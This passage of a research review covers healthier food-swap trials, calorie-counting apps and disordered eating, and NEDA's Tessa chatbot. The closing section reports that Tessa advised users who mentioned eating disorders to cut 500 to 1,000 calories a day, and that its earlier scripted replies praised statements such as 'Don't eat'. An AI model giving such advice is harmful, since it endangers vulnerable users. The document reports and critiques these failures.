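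Shoppers were also less likely to accept the swaps that saved the most energy, which is a problem for designers. Forwood and colleagues compare their result with an older trial in a real online supermarket, where swaps reduced saturated fat by 10%. That system could suggest products from anywhere in the shop, such as yogurt in place of cream.

Bunten, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *A randomised experiment of health, cost and social norm message frames*, tested whether changing the message shown with healthier grocery swaps would persuade more people to accept them. They assigned 900 UK adults to see swaps described as lower in calories, cheaper or more popular, and analysed data from 713. Acceptance was 14.3% with the health message, 11.5% with the cost message and 13.2% with the popularity message, but these differences could be due to chance. The swaps removed about 30 kcal (0.9%) from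 the average basket and slightly reduced its saturated fat, but did not change its sugar or salt.

Jansen and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 550 Dutch adults to choose one of six products in each of four categories, such as pizza and muesli bars. The control group's four choices had a combined nutrient score of 18.0, where lower is healthier. Offering a healthier swap lowered the score by 9.6 points, and showing Nutri-Score labels lowered it by 3.3. A message that Dutch consumers "more often choose healthy products" had no clear effect. But the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers removed prices and brand names, two common reasons to refuse a swap. The suggested product was also always the healthiest of the six.

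### Health and climate swaps together

Some healthy foods, such as low-fat dairy, have a large carbon footprint, and some low-carbon foods, such as certain meat substitutes, are unhealthy. A recommender that pursues one goal could therefore set back the other. Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint* with 1,201 US adults recruited in May and June 2025.

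Participants shopped once a week for three weeks in a simulated store with 5,550 products. They had a $50 budget for six types of food, including meat, dairy and snacks. The first visit had no intervention. For the next two visits, the researchers randomly assigned people to health swaps, climate swaps, both, or neither. In the swap groups, every product had a grade of A, B, C, D or F, and choosing a C, D or F product brought up alternatives graded A or B.

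The trial had two primary outcomes. Healthfulness was the average nutrient score of the chosen products, from 1 to 100, with higher scores for healthier food. Carbon footprint was the average emissions per kilogram of product. The averages on the first visit were 57.7 points and 8.5 kg. The table shows how each group changed compared with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of swap | Healthfulness | Carbon footprint (kg) |
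|---|---|---|
| Health | +4.7 (3.3 to 6.0) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.8) |
| Climate | +2.4 (1.1 to 3.7) | −3.3 (−4.6 to −2.1) |
| Both | +4.0 (2.7 to 5.4) | −2.8 (−4.1 to −1.6) |

Climate swaps helped health about half as much as health swaps did. Health swaps had no clear effect on the climate. The interval for their effect on carbon includes a rise of about 9%, so a modest conflict between health and climate goals remains possible, though the trial found no evidence of one.

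The combined swaps did almost as well on each goal as the swaps designed for that goal alone. The matching rule probably helped, because it required an alternative to be better on one measure, at least as good on the other, and not graded poorly on either. With a weighted score, by contrast, a large gain for the climate can outweigh a loss for health. Grummon and colleagues note that their results may not apply to retailers that merge the two goals into one score.

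The two goals also overlapped in this store, where healthier products generally had lower footprints. Similarly, *Switches in food and beverage product purchases can reduce greenhouse gas emissions*, a modelling study of Australian groceries, estimated that switching to very similar products with lower emissions could cut total grocery emissions by 26% with little change in the average health rating.

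The swaps probably did less than they appear to in the table. In the health group, the store offered an average of 2.3 swaps per visit and people accepted 27% of them, or about 0.6 swaps. The average basket held 11.3 products, so a 4.7-point rise in the average product score means about 53 extra points in total. If swaps had caused the whole rise, each accepted swap would have had to improve a product's score by about 85 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit must have come some other way, most likely because the grades led people to choose better products before any swap appeared. The trial can't separate the two effects because every group with swaps also had grades.

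### Tests in real shops and apps

Simulated shops let researchers see a whole basket and control what people are offered, but participants don't have to eat what they choose. Grummon and colleagues told participants that 25 of them would receive the groceries they chose, which gave them a reason to choose food they wanted. Those 25 received an extra $50 instead.

*Consumer behaviour and experiences in a naturalistic online grocery store* compared 144 US adults' choices in a simulated shop and a real one. Correlations between their spending in the two shops ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, depending on the type of food, so spending in the simulated shop accounted for only about 13% to 45% of the variation between people in real spending. Simulated purchases also can't show whether people would eat the healthier food they choose.

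*Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases* (Wu, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test in a real shop. Researchers gave 185 Australians with high blood pressure a browser extension, which suggested less salty products to half of them while they shopped at their usual online supermarket. Over 12 weeks, the packaged food that this half bought had 204 mg less sodium per 1,000 kcal than the control group's (95% confidence interval 56 to 352), a fall of about 16%. The effect was as large in the last month as in the first. The group that received suggestions also got fortnightly emails about controlling blood pressure, which may have contributed.

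The researchers detected no change in blood pressure, sodium in urine or overall diet quality. But they recruited fewer than the 1,966 people they had planned, and the smaller trial could easily have missed the drop in blood pressure of about 1 mmHg that they would expect from this reduction in salt.

In *A Behaviorally Informed Mobile App to Improve the Nutritional Quality*, Piernas, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested an app that suggests swaps when a shopper scans a barcode. They randomly assigned 112 UK adults to the app or a version that only recorded purchases. Saturated fat fell by 0.56 g per 100 g of food among people who had chosen to work on fat, and sugar fell by 1 g among those who had chosen sugar. The trial mainly tested whether a larger one would be practical, and the analysis included only 12 people in each of the two control groups.

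Two 2025 studies show how hard such tests are to run. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Chinese restaurants on the delivery app ELEME to add a reduced-salt option, a health message, both or neither (*Can behavioural nudges promote reduced-salt dish orders on meal delivery apps?*). Most restaurants did not make the changes. The researchers then used 772 restaurants that had changed nothing as the control group and 131 that had complied as the treatment groups, so the comparison was no longer randomised.

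Restaurants whose menus offered a reduced-salt option received more reduced-salt orders, especially when that option was the default. But the restaurants that complied averaged about 2.5 times as many orders as the control restaurants, and the analysis compared the number of reduced-salt orders without adjusting for this, so the result is weak evidence that the menus changed what people ate.

The other study, *Promoting environmentally sustainable food purchases in online grocery shopping*, tested environmental labels on a real UK supermarket's website. Of 161 eligible people, 57 installed the study's browser extension and only 22 then shopped. The labels made no significant difference, but a trial this small could detect only very large effects.

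### Compensation

People who have done something virtuous sometimes treat it as permission to indulge, which psychologists call self-licensing. It is one cause of risk compensation. A shopper who accepts a recommendation for healthier biscuits might then buy ice cream.

Forwood and colleagues found that people in the groups with swaps did not make significantly less healthy choices, either in the products they chose before any swap replaced them or in the last item on the list, "a treat for you to eat now".

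This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The estimated effect on people's initial choices was a rise of 14 kJ per 100 g, with a confidence interval from −32 to 60. A rise of 24 kJ would have cancelled the whole benefit of the swaps, and the interval includes a rise that large. About half of the people in the swap groups also got their offers at checkout, so they chose their treat knowing that swaps were coming but before they had accepted any.

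Bunten and colleagues offered all their swaps at checkout to prevent compensation. That may be good design for a shop, but it meant they could not detect compensation within the basket. They also had no group without swaps, so their 30 kcal reduction is only the difference between each basket before and after the offers.

The 2026 trial gives better evidence about the whole basket. Its outcomes covered everything people chose, so any added ice cream would have reduced the measured benefit. The baskets still improved. Health scores also held up on the second visit with swaps, a week after the first. But these scores are averages per product, so they would not show whether someone chose healthier biscuits but bought two packets. Total spending fell, which makes this less likely.

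Preiner and colleagues asked 154 adults in Israel to place a hypothetical lunch order on a mock delivery app on each of three days. Some saw a menu with more healthy options, some saw feedback on how healthy their order was, some saw both, and the control group saw neither. Orders became healthier on the second day. On the third, the control group's average score fell by 12.7%, just short of statistical significance.

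The researchers suggest that people may have rewarded themselves for the previous day's healthy choices (licensing), but they did not test this. If the nudges had caused licensing, scores should have fallen most in the groups that got them. Instead, the score of the group that got both nudges rose by 5.2%, although this could be due to chance.

Researchers have not established whether people compensate outside the shop, for instance by adding salt at the table or eating more in restaurants. The urine tests in the Australian salt trial could have detected this, because they reflect all the salt a person eats, but the trial was too small for its null result to be strong evidence.

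### Cost

No trial found that swaps made shopping more expensive. In the 2026 trial, where recommended products could cost more than the originals, average spending fell by $1.70 with health swaps, $2.30 with climate swaps and $1.40 with both. In the Australian salt trial, the average shop cost A$114 with swaps and A$129 without, but it was already slightly lower in the swap group at the start. The older simulations provide little evidence about cost because Forwood and colleagues matched prices, Bunten and colleagues offered only cheaper products, and Jansen and colleagues showed no prices.

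Swaps might still help richer shoppers more. In the trial by Forwood and colleagues, the odds of accepting a swap rose by 11% with each step from the most deprived fifth of areas to the least deprived, or about 50% in total. Bunten and colleagues found no clear difference by income.

### Enjoyment, autonomy and guilt

Shoppers mostly liked the offers. In the 2015 trial, people in the swap groups rated their shopping experience slightly higher than the control group. Ratings rose further when the swaps were described as something shoppers had agreed to, but shoppers did not accept more of them. In the Dutch trial, 54% of those offered a swap wanted such offers in their usual online shop, and in the 2026 trial 85% approved of grocery stores offering health swaps.

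Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, similarly found that persuasive explanations led more people to choose sustainable coffee and hotels, without reducing satisfaction with the choice. But being satisfied with a choice is different from enjoying the product. Nobody ate the food in the simulated trials, so those trials could not measure whether people enjoyed it.

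A swap also leaves the original product available, so it limits the shopper's autonomy only a little. Ranking can be more restrictive. Jesse and Jannach point out that a recommender no longer respects freedom of choice if it filters out some options entirely, and users can't object to a dish they are never shown.

The clearest adverse effect in any of these trials is an increase in negative emotions. In the trial by Grummon and colleagues, all three kinds of swap increased self-reported guilt, shame and worry while shopping by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Positive feelings, such as pride, did not change. Some researchers regard such guilt as an "emotional tax" to weigh against the benefits, while others think food information has to provoke some emotion if people are to act on it.

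An increase this small probably does little harm to most shoppers, but the trial did not separately study people prone to eating disorders, for whom guilt about food is more serious.

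## Diet and fitness apps and disordered eating

Food swaps made shoppers feel slightly guiltier about a few groceries. Calorie-counting apps show a calorie count for everything their users eat, every day, so they could do much more harm to someone prone to an eating disorder. MyFitnessPal, the best known of these apps, has 180 million users worldwide, according to *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*.

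The apps help some people. In *Comparing Self-Monitoring Strategies for Weight Loss in a Smartphone App* (Patel, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), 105 adults with overweight or obesity tracked their diet with MyFitnessPal in a 12-week trial. The researchers concluded that a commercial app with tailored goals can produce clinically significant weight loss.

Surveys find more disordered eating among people who use diet and fitness apps than among people who don't. Disordered eating includes fasting, binge eating, purging and compulsive exercise, whether or not the person has a diagnosable illness such as anorexia. Many patients also say the apps made them worse. Randomised trials have not found that the apps cause such symptoms, but the most relevant trial left out the people most likely to be harmed.

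### From a weight goal to a daily target

The core of a calorie-counting app is a short calculation. The user enters height, weight, age, sex, usual activity and a goal. Apps differ in the details, but a common method starts with the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, which estimates the energy a body uses at rest. For women, the equation is

resting energy (kcal a day) = 10 × weight in kg + 6.25 × height in cm − 5 × age − 161

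Suppose a 21-year-old student is 165 cm tall and weighs 58 kg, a healthy weight for her height. She describes herself as sedentary and asks to lose half a kilogram a week until she weighs 50 kg.

- Resting energy: 580 + 1,031 − 105 − 161 = 1,345 kcal
- Total energy use: 1,345 × 1.2, the usual multiplier for a sedentary person = 1,614 kcal
- Daily deficit: half a kilogram of body fat stores about 3,850 kcal, or 550 kcal for each day of the week
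- Daily target: 1,614 − 550 = 1,064 kcal

This calorie target is unsafe because it is well below what her body uses at rest. Many apps have a minimum target, often 1,200 kcal for women, and would raise hers to that, but 1,200 is still below her resting needs. Her goal weight of 50 kg is also a problem, because it would give her a body mass index of 18.4, and anything under 18.5 counts as underweight. An app can calculate a calorie target for an unhealthy goal as easily as for a healthy one, so it needs a separate rule to refuse unhealthy goals. *Desire to Be Underweight*, a study of one weight-loss app, counted 1,261 users with goals in the underweight range.

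A target can also mislead someone whose goal is sensible. If the student is on her feet all day waiting tables, a multiplier of 1.55 would be more realistic, and she would use about 2,085 kcal a day. Eating 1,200 would leave her 885 kcal short instead of 414.

Simple forecasts of weight loss are flawed in a different way because they are based on a constant calorie deficit, although a lighter body uses less energy. By the same equation, the student would use about 96 kcal a day less at 50 kg than at 58 kg. Her weight loss would therefore slow by nearly a quarter even if she kept to 1,200 kcal a day, and she might conclude that she was eating too much.

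The calculation doesn't include a user's history, so a woman recovering from anorexia gets the same target as a woman of the same size who has never dieted. *Perceptions of Dietary mHealth Apps Among Adolescents* also notes a concern that calorie counting may teach people to follow numbers instead of their own hunger.

### Feedback and prompts

*Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021) describes how MyFitnessPal displayed calories at the time of her research. The app subtracted the food a user logged during the day from their calorie target and showed the remaining calories in green. The number turned red once the user went over the target, and the shade was the same whether they were over by one calorie or 1,000.

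Many apps add the estimated calories burned in a workout to the day's allowance, so a 5 km run might add 290 kcal. For someone who exercises compulsively, this can make food seem like something they have to earn.

Reminders encourage people to log every day, and streaks reward them for doing so. In *A mixed-methods longitudinal examination of weight-related self-monitoring and disordered eating* (Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues, 2024), one person described getting out of bed at night, though tired, to go for a run and keep a streak going. Another logged a banana and got a prompt to watch her sugar intake.

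MyFitnessPal also had a button for closing the day's diary, which brought up one of two messages. As far as Eikey could tell, users who had logged less than 1,000 kcal got a warning that they were probably not eating enough. Everyone else got a forecast of their weight in a few weeks if every day were like that one. The threshold did not depend on the user's own target, so an athlete who needed 2,500 kcal and ate 1,100 would have got a forecast of weight loss instead of a warning. Many of the women Eikey interviewed said that both messages encouraged them to keep losing weight.

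McCaig, Elliott and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement with MyFitnessPal in eating disorders*, analysed 1,695 comments about the app from three online forums on eating disorders. Commenters said that people who logged very little food or set an underweight goal might get a warning or no weight forecast, and that the company closed some accounts and directed their owners to a crisis website. Some commenters called these measures punitive or judgemental, and many got round them or moved to an app that had none. Safeguards may do little good for people at risk if they drive them to an app with fewer protections, though comments from these forums can't show how many others the measures helped.

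### How people with eating disorders describe the apps

Eikey interviewed 24 women aged 18 to 23 at an American university, all of whom said they had a current or past eating disorder. Seventeen had no professional diagnosis. Those who still used a diet or fitness app (also 17) talked through their thoughts while using it. Eikey identified eight kinds of negative consequence from using these apps.

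| Consequence | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Fixation on numbers | Knowing the calories in every food before logging it |
| Rigid diet | Eating the same foods each day because they knew the calorie content |
| Obsession | Thoughts about food and exercise that got in the way of schoolwork |
| App dependency | Anxiety after giving up the app, and sometimes downloading it again for relief |
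| High sense of achievement | Feeling rewarded by green for eating less than the target |
| Extreme negative emotions | Guilt, embarrassment and shame at going into the red |
| Motivation from "negative" messages | Taking a warning as encouragement to continue |
| Excess competition | Trying to eat less and less each day |

These problems also affected women who were using an app to gain weight or recover. The interviews provide good evidence of how particular features can feed an existing disorder, but much less evidence that apps start one, because 20 of the 24 women thought their disorder had begun before they used an app. Eikey also points out that she did not test the features, so changing the red number to grey, for instance, might help or make no difference.

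Honary and colleagues studied young people more generally in 2019. According to Eikey's summary, almost half of the participants had unhealthy eating or exercise behaviours from using diet and fitness apps. This suggests that the problem extends beyond people with a known disorder, but the finding also depends on participants' own account of the cause.

In *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders*, Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017) surveyed 105 people diagnosed with an eating disorder, about three quarters of whom had used MyFitnessPal. Of those users, 73% thought the app had contributed to their condition, a figure that is widely quoted. McCaig and colleagues give the counts as 57 of 78 users, or 54% of everyone surveyed. The 57 include people who thought the app had contributed only "somewhat". About 30% of users said it had contributed "very much", according to Moody,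 Ross and colleagues (2025) in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology and Disordered Eating Behaviour*.

Later papers report the figure differently. Moody and colleagues give it as 83%, apparently by mistake. Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues write that 75% of participants believed the app had contributed to the development of their disorder, which seems to confuse the share who used it with the share who blamed it. The survey asked whether the app had contributed to the disorder, which could mean prolonging it as well as starting it. People in treatment may also be looking for an explanation of how they became ill, and their answers can't show what would have happened without the app.

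Some users with disordered eating say the app helped them. *Desire to Be Underweight* found 13 people with underweight goals who had posted about how the app affected their disordered eating. Eight said it reduced their symptoms, four said it made them worse, and one said both. All seven people with current binge eating among their listed symptoms were in the first group. A calorie limit might well help someone who binges and harm someone who starves themselves. But seven of the eight people who said the app helped were already underweight, which is a reason to be cautious about their reports.

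### Comparing users with non-users

Moody and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of diet and fitness trackers with 10,584 participants in total. Most were one-off surveys. Seven of the eight surveys with an overall measure of disordered eating found more of it among users.

The size of the difference varied a lot. In a survey of 1,357 people, mostly women, those who had ever used a calorie-tracking app scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than those who hadn't. If scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the average user scored higher than about 83% of non-users. A survey of 122 men found a similar gap of 0.91. Both studies recruited through health, fitness or wellness sites, which may attract unusually committed calorie counters. Among 495 Chinese students, the correlation between app use and disordered eating was 0.49 for women but only a statistically non-significant 0.12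 for men. *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology* (2017), a survey of 493 American students, found that calorie tracker use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people restricted their food.

People's reasons for using an app seem to matter. In the survey of 1,357 people, those who counted calories to change their weight or shape scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on disordered eating than those who did so for their health.

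Moody and colleagues assessed 21 observational studies, and only 11 of them adjusted for any other difference between people, such as age or body mass index. That makes it hard to know how much of the gap is due to the app.

### Which came first

Diet and fitness apps may cause symptoms of disordered eating, or people who already have symptoms may seek out the apps, which researchers call reverse causation. A strong wish to be thinner could also lead someone both to count calories and to skip meals, in which case neither causes the other. A one-off survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

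*Calorie tracking and energy balance* (Slama, Halioua and Claussen, 2026) reports a survey of 5,902 German-speaking Instagram followers of three fitness influencers. Of the respondents, 68% tracked calories fully or partly. Women who said they were eating fewer calories than they burned were 6.9 times as likely to track fully, relative to not tracking, as women who said they were eating about as many as they burned. The likelihood of tracking fully, relative to not tracking, also roughly doubled with each one-standard-deviation increase in a woman's drive for thinness. A likely explanation is that people on a diet count calories. Women who were more anxious about their appearance, and avoided situations because of it, were slightly less likely to track fully once the analysis accounted for drive for thinness and other factors, so some people with body-image problems may avoid the apps.

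Studies that follow people over time can help establish the order of events. In a Canadian study of 676 adults that Moody and colleagues review, people with an eating-disorder diagnosis had 5.3 times the odds of using an activity tracker. This fits reverse causation, in which the disorder leads people to use trackers. Their odds of using a food tracker were 3.3 times as high, but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors.

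*Using apps to self-monitor diet and physical activity* (2022) tested reverse causation more directly, with 1,446 young adults who had also been surveyed as adolescents. App users were more likely to fast or purge, even after the researchers adjusted for whether participants had done so in adolescence. This suggests that long-standing symptoms alone don't explain the link. But the two surveys were about eight years apart, so many users could have developed symptoms in between and then downloaded an app.

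In 2022, Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues invited 691 people from the same project to take another survey, and 138 did. It asked about nine ways of controlling weight, including skipping meals, vomiting and taking diet pills. People who had used an app to manage their weight in 2018 had taken up an average of 0.89 more of these behaviours by 2022 than people who hadn't, after adjustment for their starting level (p = 0.012). The difference for people who had used an app to eat healthily was 0.67, just short of statistical significance. Whether the app tracked food or exercise made no significant difference.

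This is suggestive but weak evidence that the apps cause harm. The researchers compared three motives on four outcomes, and only one of the 12 results was significant. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The comparison also can't separate the effect of using an app from the effect of wanting to manage one's weight, since many of the people who didn't use an app for that purpose presumably didn't have that goal. The study would have needed a group who wanted to lose weight just as much but didn't use an app.

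The team also interviewed 25 app users and heard four histories. For some, tracking came first and seemed to lead to disordered eating. Others already had symptoms, which the app made worse in some cases and not in others. Some had no symptoms. Several also described a cycle in which a low calorie limit left them hungry, they binged, and they then felt guilty about exceeding the limit. The competing explanations could therefore each be right about different people, and an average across all users would describe few of them well.

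### Experiments with tracking apps

Random assignment removes both reverse causation and the effect of motive. In the most relevant trial, published in 2021, Samantha Hahn and colleagues asked half of a group of 200 female students at the University of Michigan to use MyFitnessPal for a month. They hypothesized that eating-disorder risk would increase more in the app group, according to the trial's registration, reproduced on trials.co.

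Moody and colleagues found almost no difference in disordered-eating scores between the app group and the comparison group (β = −0.04). The odds of fasting were about half as high in the app group and the odds of binge eating about 1.5 times as high, but neither difference was significant. Few people fasted or binged, so these estimates are very imprecise. Nobody reported purging, so the trial could not test whether the app affected it.

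The exclusions limit the result more than the sample size does. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which uses data from the same trial, reports that the researchers excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, who scored high on a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, or who had tracked her diet in the past year. This was reasonable because they thought the app might be harmful, but it means the trial shows what happens when women at low risk use the app for a month because a researcher asked them to. Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues note that even in this group, a few women reported negative effects.

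Two other randomised trials in the review also found no harm. One assigned MyFitnessPal to some of the 250 adults in a New Zealand weight-loss programme and found no difference in disordered eating after 12 months, but more than 20% of participants dropped out and many of the rest didn't follow the instructions. McCaig and colleagues point out that these instructions called for daily use only in the first month and then for one week a month, which is very different from the constant use that patients describe. In the other trial, women who wore a Fitbit activity tracker for ten days were less likely to report restricting their food or bingeing than women who didn't wear one.

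*Mobile Food Tracking Apps* (Aslanova, Valieva and colleagues, 2024) followed 26 Russian women who tracked their food for a month with the app FatSecret. None had a diagnosed eating disorder, and the researchers told them to maintain their weight. Two withdrew after two weeks because they felt much worse. Among the other 24, anxiety fell, and so did eating in response to emotions or the sight of food. Depression scores rose from 4.5 to 5.6 by the end of the month and then fell to 4.3, but neither change was significant.

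The data don't firmly support the paper's conclusion that the general risk of disordered eating increased after tracking. The average score on a 78-point scale rose from 6.1 before tracking to 7.8 a month after it ended, but the change was not significant (p = 0.14 across the three measurements), and both scores were far below 20, the threshold that suggests a problem. The study also had no control group, so weekly group meetings or the time of year could account for any changes.

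The two withdrawals may matter more than the averages, which exclude the women who withdrew. If each of those women's scores had risen by 20 points, including them would have increased the average rise from 1.75 points to 3.2. Studies that analyse only people who finish can miss the harm being studied when it occurs in those who withdraw.

### Trials with adolescents

*Effectiveness of mHealth interventions targeting physical activity, sedentary behaviour, sleep or nutrition* (Baumann, Singh and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine randomised trials of digital health programmes for adolescents and young adults. In three trials with 732 participants, eating-disorder symptoms fell by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.44). Anxiety fell by 0.19 standard deviations across six trials, and depression showed no clear change.

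Some individual trials had less favourable results. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, from the three trials that measured eating-disorder symptoms. Negative numbers mean an improvement relative to the control group.

| Programme | Eating-disorder symptoms | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-App, added to therapy | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| SB-ED, for bulimia and binge eating | −0.36 | −0.16 | not reported |
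| MyFitnessPal | −0.10 | +0.13 | −0.02 |

Depressive symptoms were also 0.16 standard deviations higher with SidekickHealth, an app that covered diet, exercise and sleep, although anxiety fell by 0.5 in the same trial.

The evidence that diet apps make people more anxious while improving their eating is weak. The MyFitnessPal trial had about 100 people in each group, and its confidence interval for anxiety runs from roughly −0.15 to +0.41. Combining it with the TC-App trial gives an interval of about −0.09 to +0.36. Both intervals include zero. The evidence for a rise in depression with SidekickHealth is also weak, because 63% of participants dropped out.

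The evidence that eating-disorder symptoms improve is not much stronger, at least for calorie counters. Most of the pooled improvement comes from the trial of SB-ED, a programme for women who already had bulimia or binge-eating disorder. Without that trial, the improvement shrinks to about 0.09 standard deviations. Baumann and colleagues also describe the participants in Hahn's MyFitnessPal trial as overweight women with a mild eating disorder who used the app for 12 weeks, but the trial excluded women with eating disorders and lasted a month, and its participants had an average body mass index of about 21. Baumann and colleagues rate eight of the nine trials at high risk of bias, so their rating of "moderate" certainty for the eating-disorder result seems generous.

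### When an average hides a vulnerable group

If one user in twenty got worse by one standard deviation and the others didn't change, a trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the average. With 100 in each group, Hahn's trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is eight times as large. If the other users improved slightly, the average might not change at all, and a trial of any size that compared only averages would miss the harm. A trial that excluded the people at risk could not detect harm to them at any sample size.

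The table shows how far each kind of study can get.

| Type of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Whether users have more symptoms | Whether the app, earlier symptoms or a wish to be thinner explains the difference |
| Interviews with patients | How a feature might make symptoms worse | Whether they would have got worse anyway |
| Survey repeated over years | Whether app use came before new symptoms | Whether motive explains both |
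| Randomised trial with low-risk people | The average effect on such people | The effect on people at higher risk |
| Randomised trial with at-risk people | The average effect on them | Which feature is responsible |

The apps may harm only a vulnerable group, which fits most of the evidence and would explain why patients describe serious problems while trials with mostly healthy people find none. But reverse causation would also explain much of this, if people whose symptoms are already getting worse are drawn to the apps and later blame them.

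Some evidence also points against harm. *Sustained Effects of Brief Electronic Self-monitoring as an Early Intervention*, a thesis from Emory University, reports a trial with 90 women who had concerns about their eating and weight. Half used an app to monitor their food for three weeks, and half used one to monitor their appetite. Binge eating and worries about body shape fell by similar amounts in both groups. Because both groups used an app, the improvement might have happened without one, but there was no sign that monitoring food was worse than monitoring appetite. In another study, which Moody and colleagues review, 68 female students used MyFitnessPal for eight weeks. When they tracked more at one point in the day, they restricted their food more at the next, but this did not carry over to the following day. The link was no stronger among women who had started with more eating-disorder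 symptoms. Neither study was large enough to rule out harm to a small minority.

Assigning a calorie counter to people with anorexia would be hard to justify. A safer experiment would recruit people with symptoms who already use one and ask a random half to stop for a month. Eikey suggests that breaks can help such users notice hunger and fullness again. None of the three randomised trials in Moody and colleagues' review tested such a break.

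## An eating-disorder chatbot that recommended weight loss

In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website to help prevent eating disorders. A randomised trial had found that Tessa reduced women's worries about their weight. The company that ran Tessa later changed how the chatbot answered questions. On 30 May 2023, NEDA withdrew the chatbot after it advised people who had mentioned an eating disorder to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day.

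Like the calorie-counting apps, Tessa selected what to tell each user rather than ranking a feed. At first it chose among replies that psychologists had written, and later it could also compose new ones. *Designing Trustworthy LLM-based Wellbeing Recommendation through Controllable Interaction* (Said and Weilenmann, 2026) describes the same shift across wellbeing apps, from selecting items to producing guidance in conversation.

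### The scripted version

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention course that worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants. Moderators cost money, so the researchers turned the course into a chatbot programme called Body Positive. X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked. After an introduction, Tessa led the user through eight conversations in a fixed order, ideally two a week, on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise and bingeing. It sent a prompt, the user typed an answer, and the software picked the next scripted reply, partly by judging whether the answer was positive or negative. Some phrases, such as "hurting myself", triggered a separate crisis script.

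Even Tessa's scripted replies sometimes praised harmful statements. Over six months, the researchers reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply offered a pat on the back for the hard work. Another user had felt best about her body when she was underweight and "could see my bones", and the reply praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral thanks, but they admit that the new reply to "Don't eat" still didn't address the plan not to eat.

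Tessa's most common problem was that it couldn't handle unexpected messages. If a user asked a question outside the script, it replied that it had no good answer yet and returned to its last prompt. This annoyed people, but it also prevented Tessa from giving diet advice that nobody had written into the script.

### The trial

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues report the trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months. According to The Hospitalist (2022), 352 women were assigned to Tessa and 348 to the waiting list, and their average age was 21. The table shows the difference between the groups, in standard deviations except in the last row.

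| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Worries about weight and shape | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

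The effects on worries and symptoms are small. The last row is more impressive, although odds ratios tend to make effects sound larger than they are. For example, if 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder for six months, odds 2.13 times as high would mean just under 90% in the Tessa group. The confidence interval is also wide, from 1.26 to 3.59. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told The Hospitalist that a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa works better than other programmes.

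The trial was also limited because Body Positive was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. During the pilot, the researchers gave people who screened positive for a disorder details of treatment providers and of NEDA's helpline. But The Hospitalist reported that NEDA had agreed to also offer Tessa to people who screened positive. The evidence therefore didn't cover part of Tessa's intended audience, even before anyone changed the software.

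### What testers received

In May 2023, news broke that NEDA was closing its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. In an email to volunteers, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, had described a pivot to Tessa, a "fully automated resource". She later said NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

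The news made people curious about the chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits", so she asked for details. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa recommended losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day, and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* adds that when she asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder, Tessa answered yes. Tessa also suggested skinfold calipers for measuring body fat, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, though it warned against losing weight quickly.

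The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023) describes a test of the chatbot Tessa by Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders. She told Tessa that she had gained a lot of weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised against weight loss because of her eating disorder. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa suggested 500 to 1,000 and told her to consult a dietitian or doctor. It suggested 500 to 750 to Jamie Drago, who works for a treatment company.

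These are standard numbers, based on the same arithmetic as calorie-counting apps. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that aiming to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia.

One physical danger is that someone who already eats only 1,200 calories a day would be left with 200 to 700 after cutting another 500 to 1,000. Many calorie-counting apps set a minimum target, but the advice Conason received was relative to what she was already eating.

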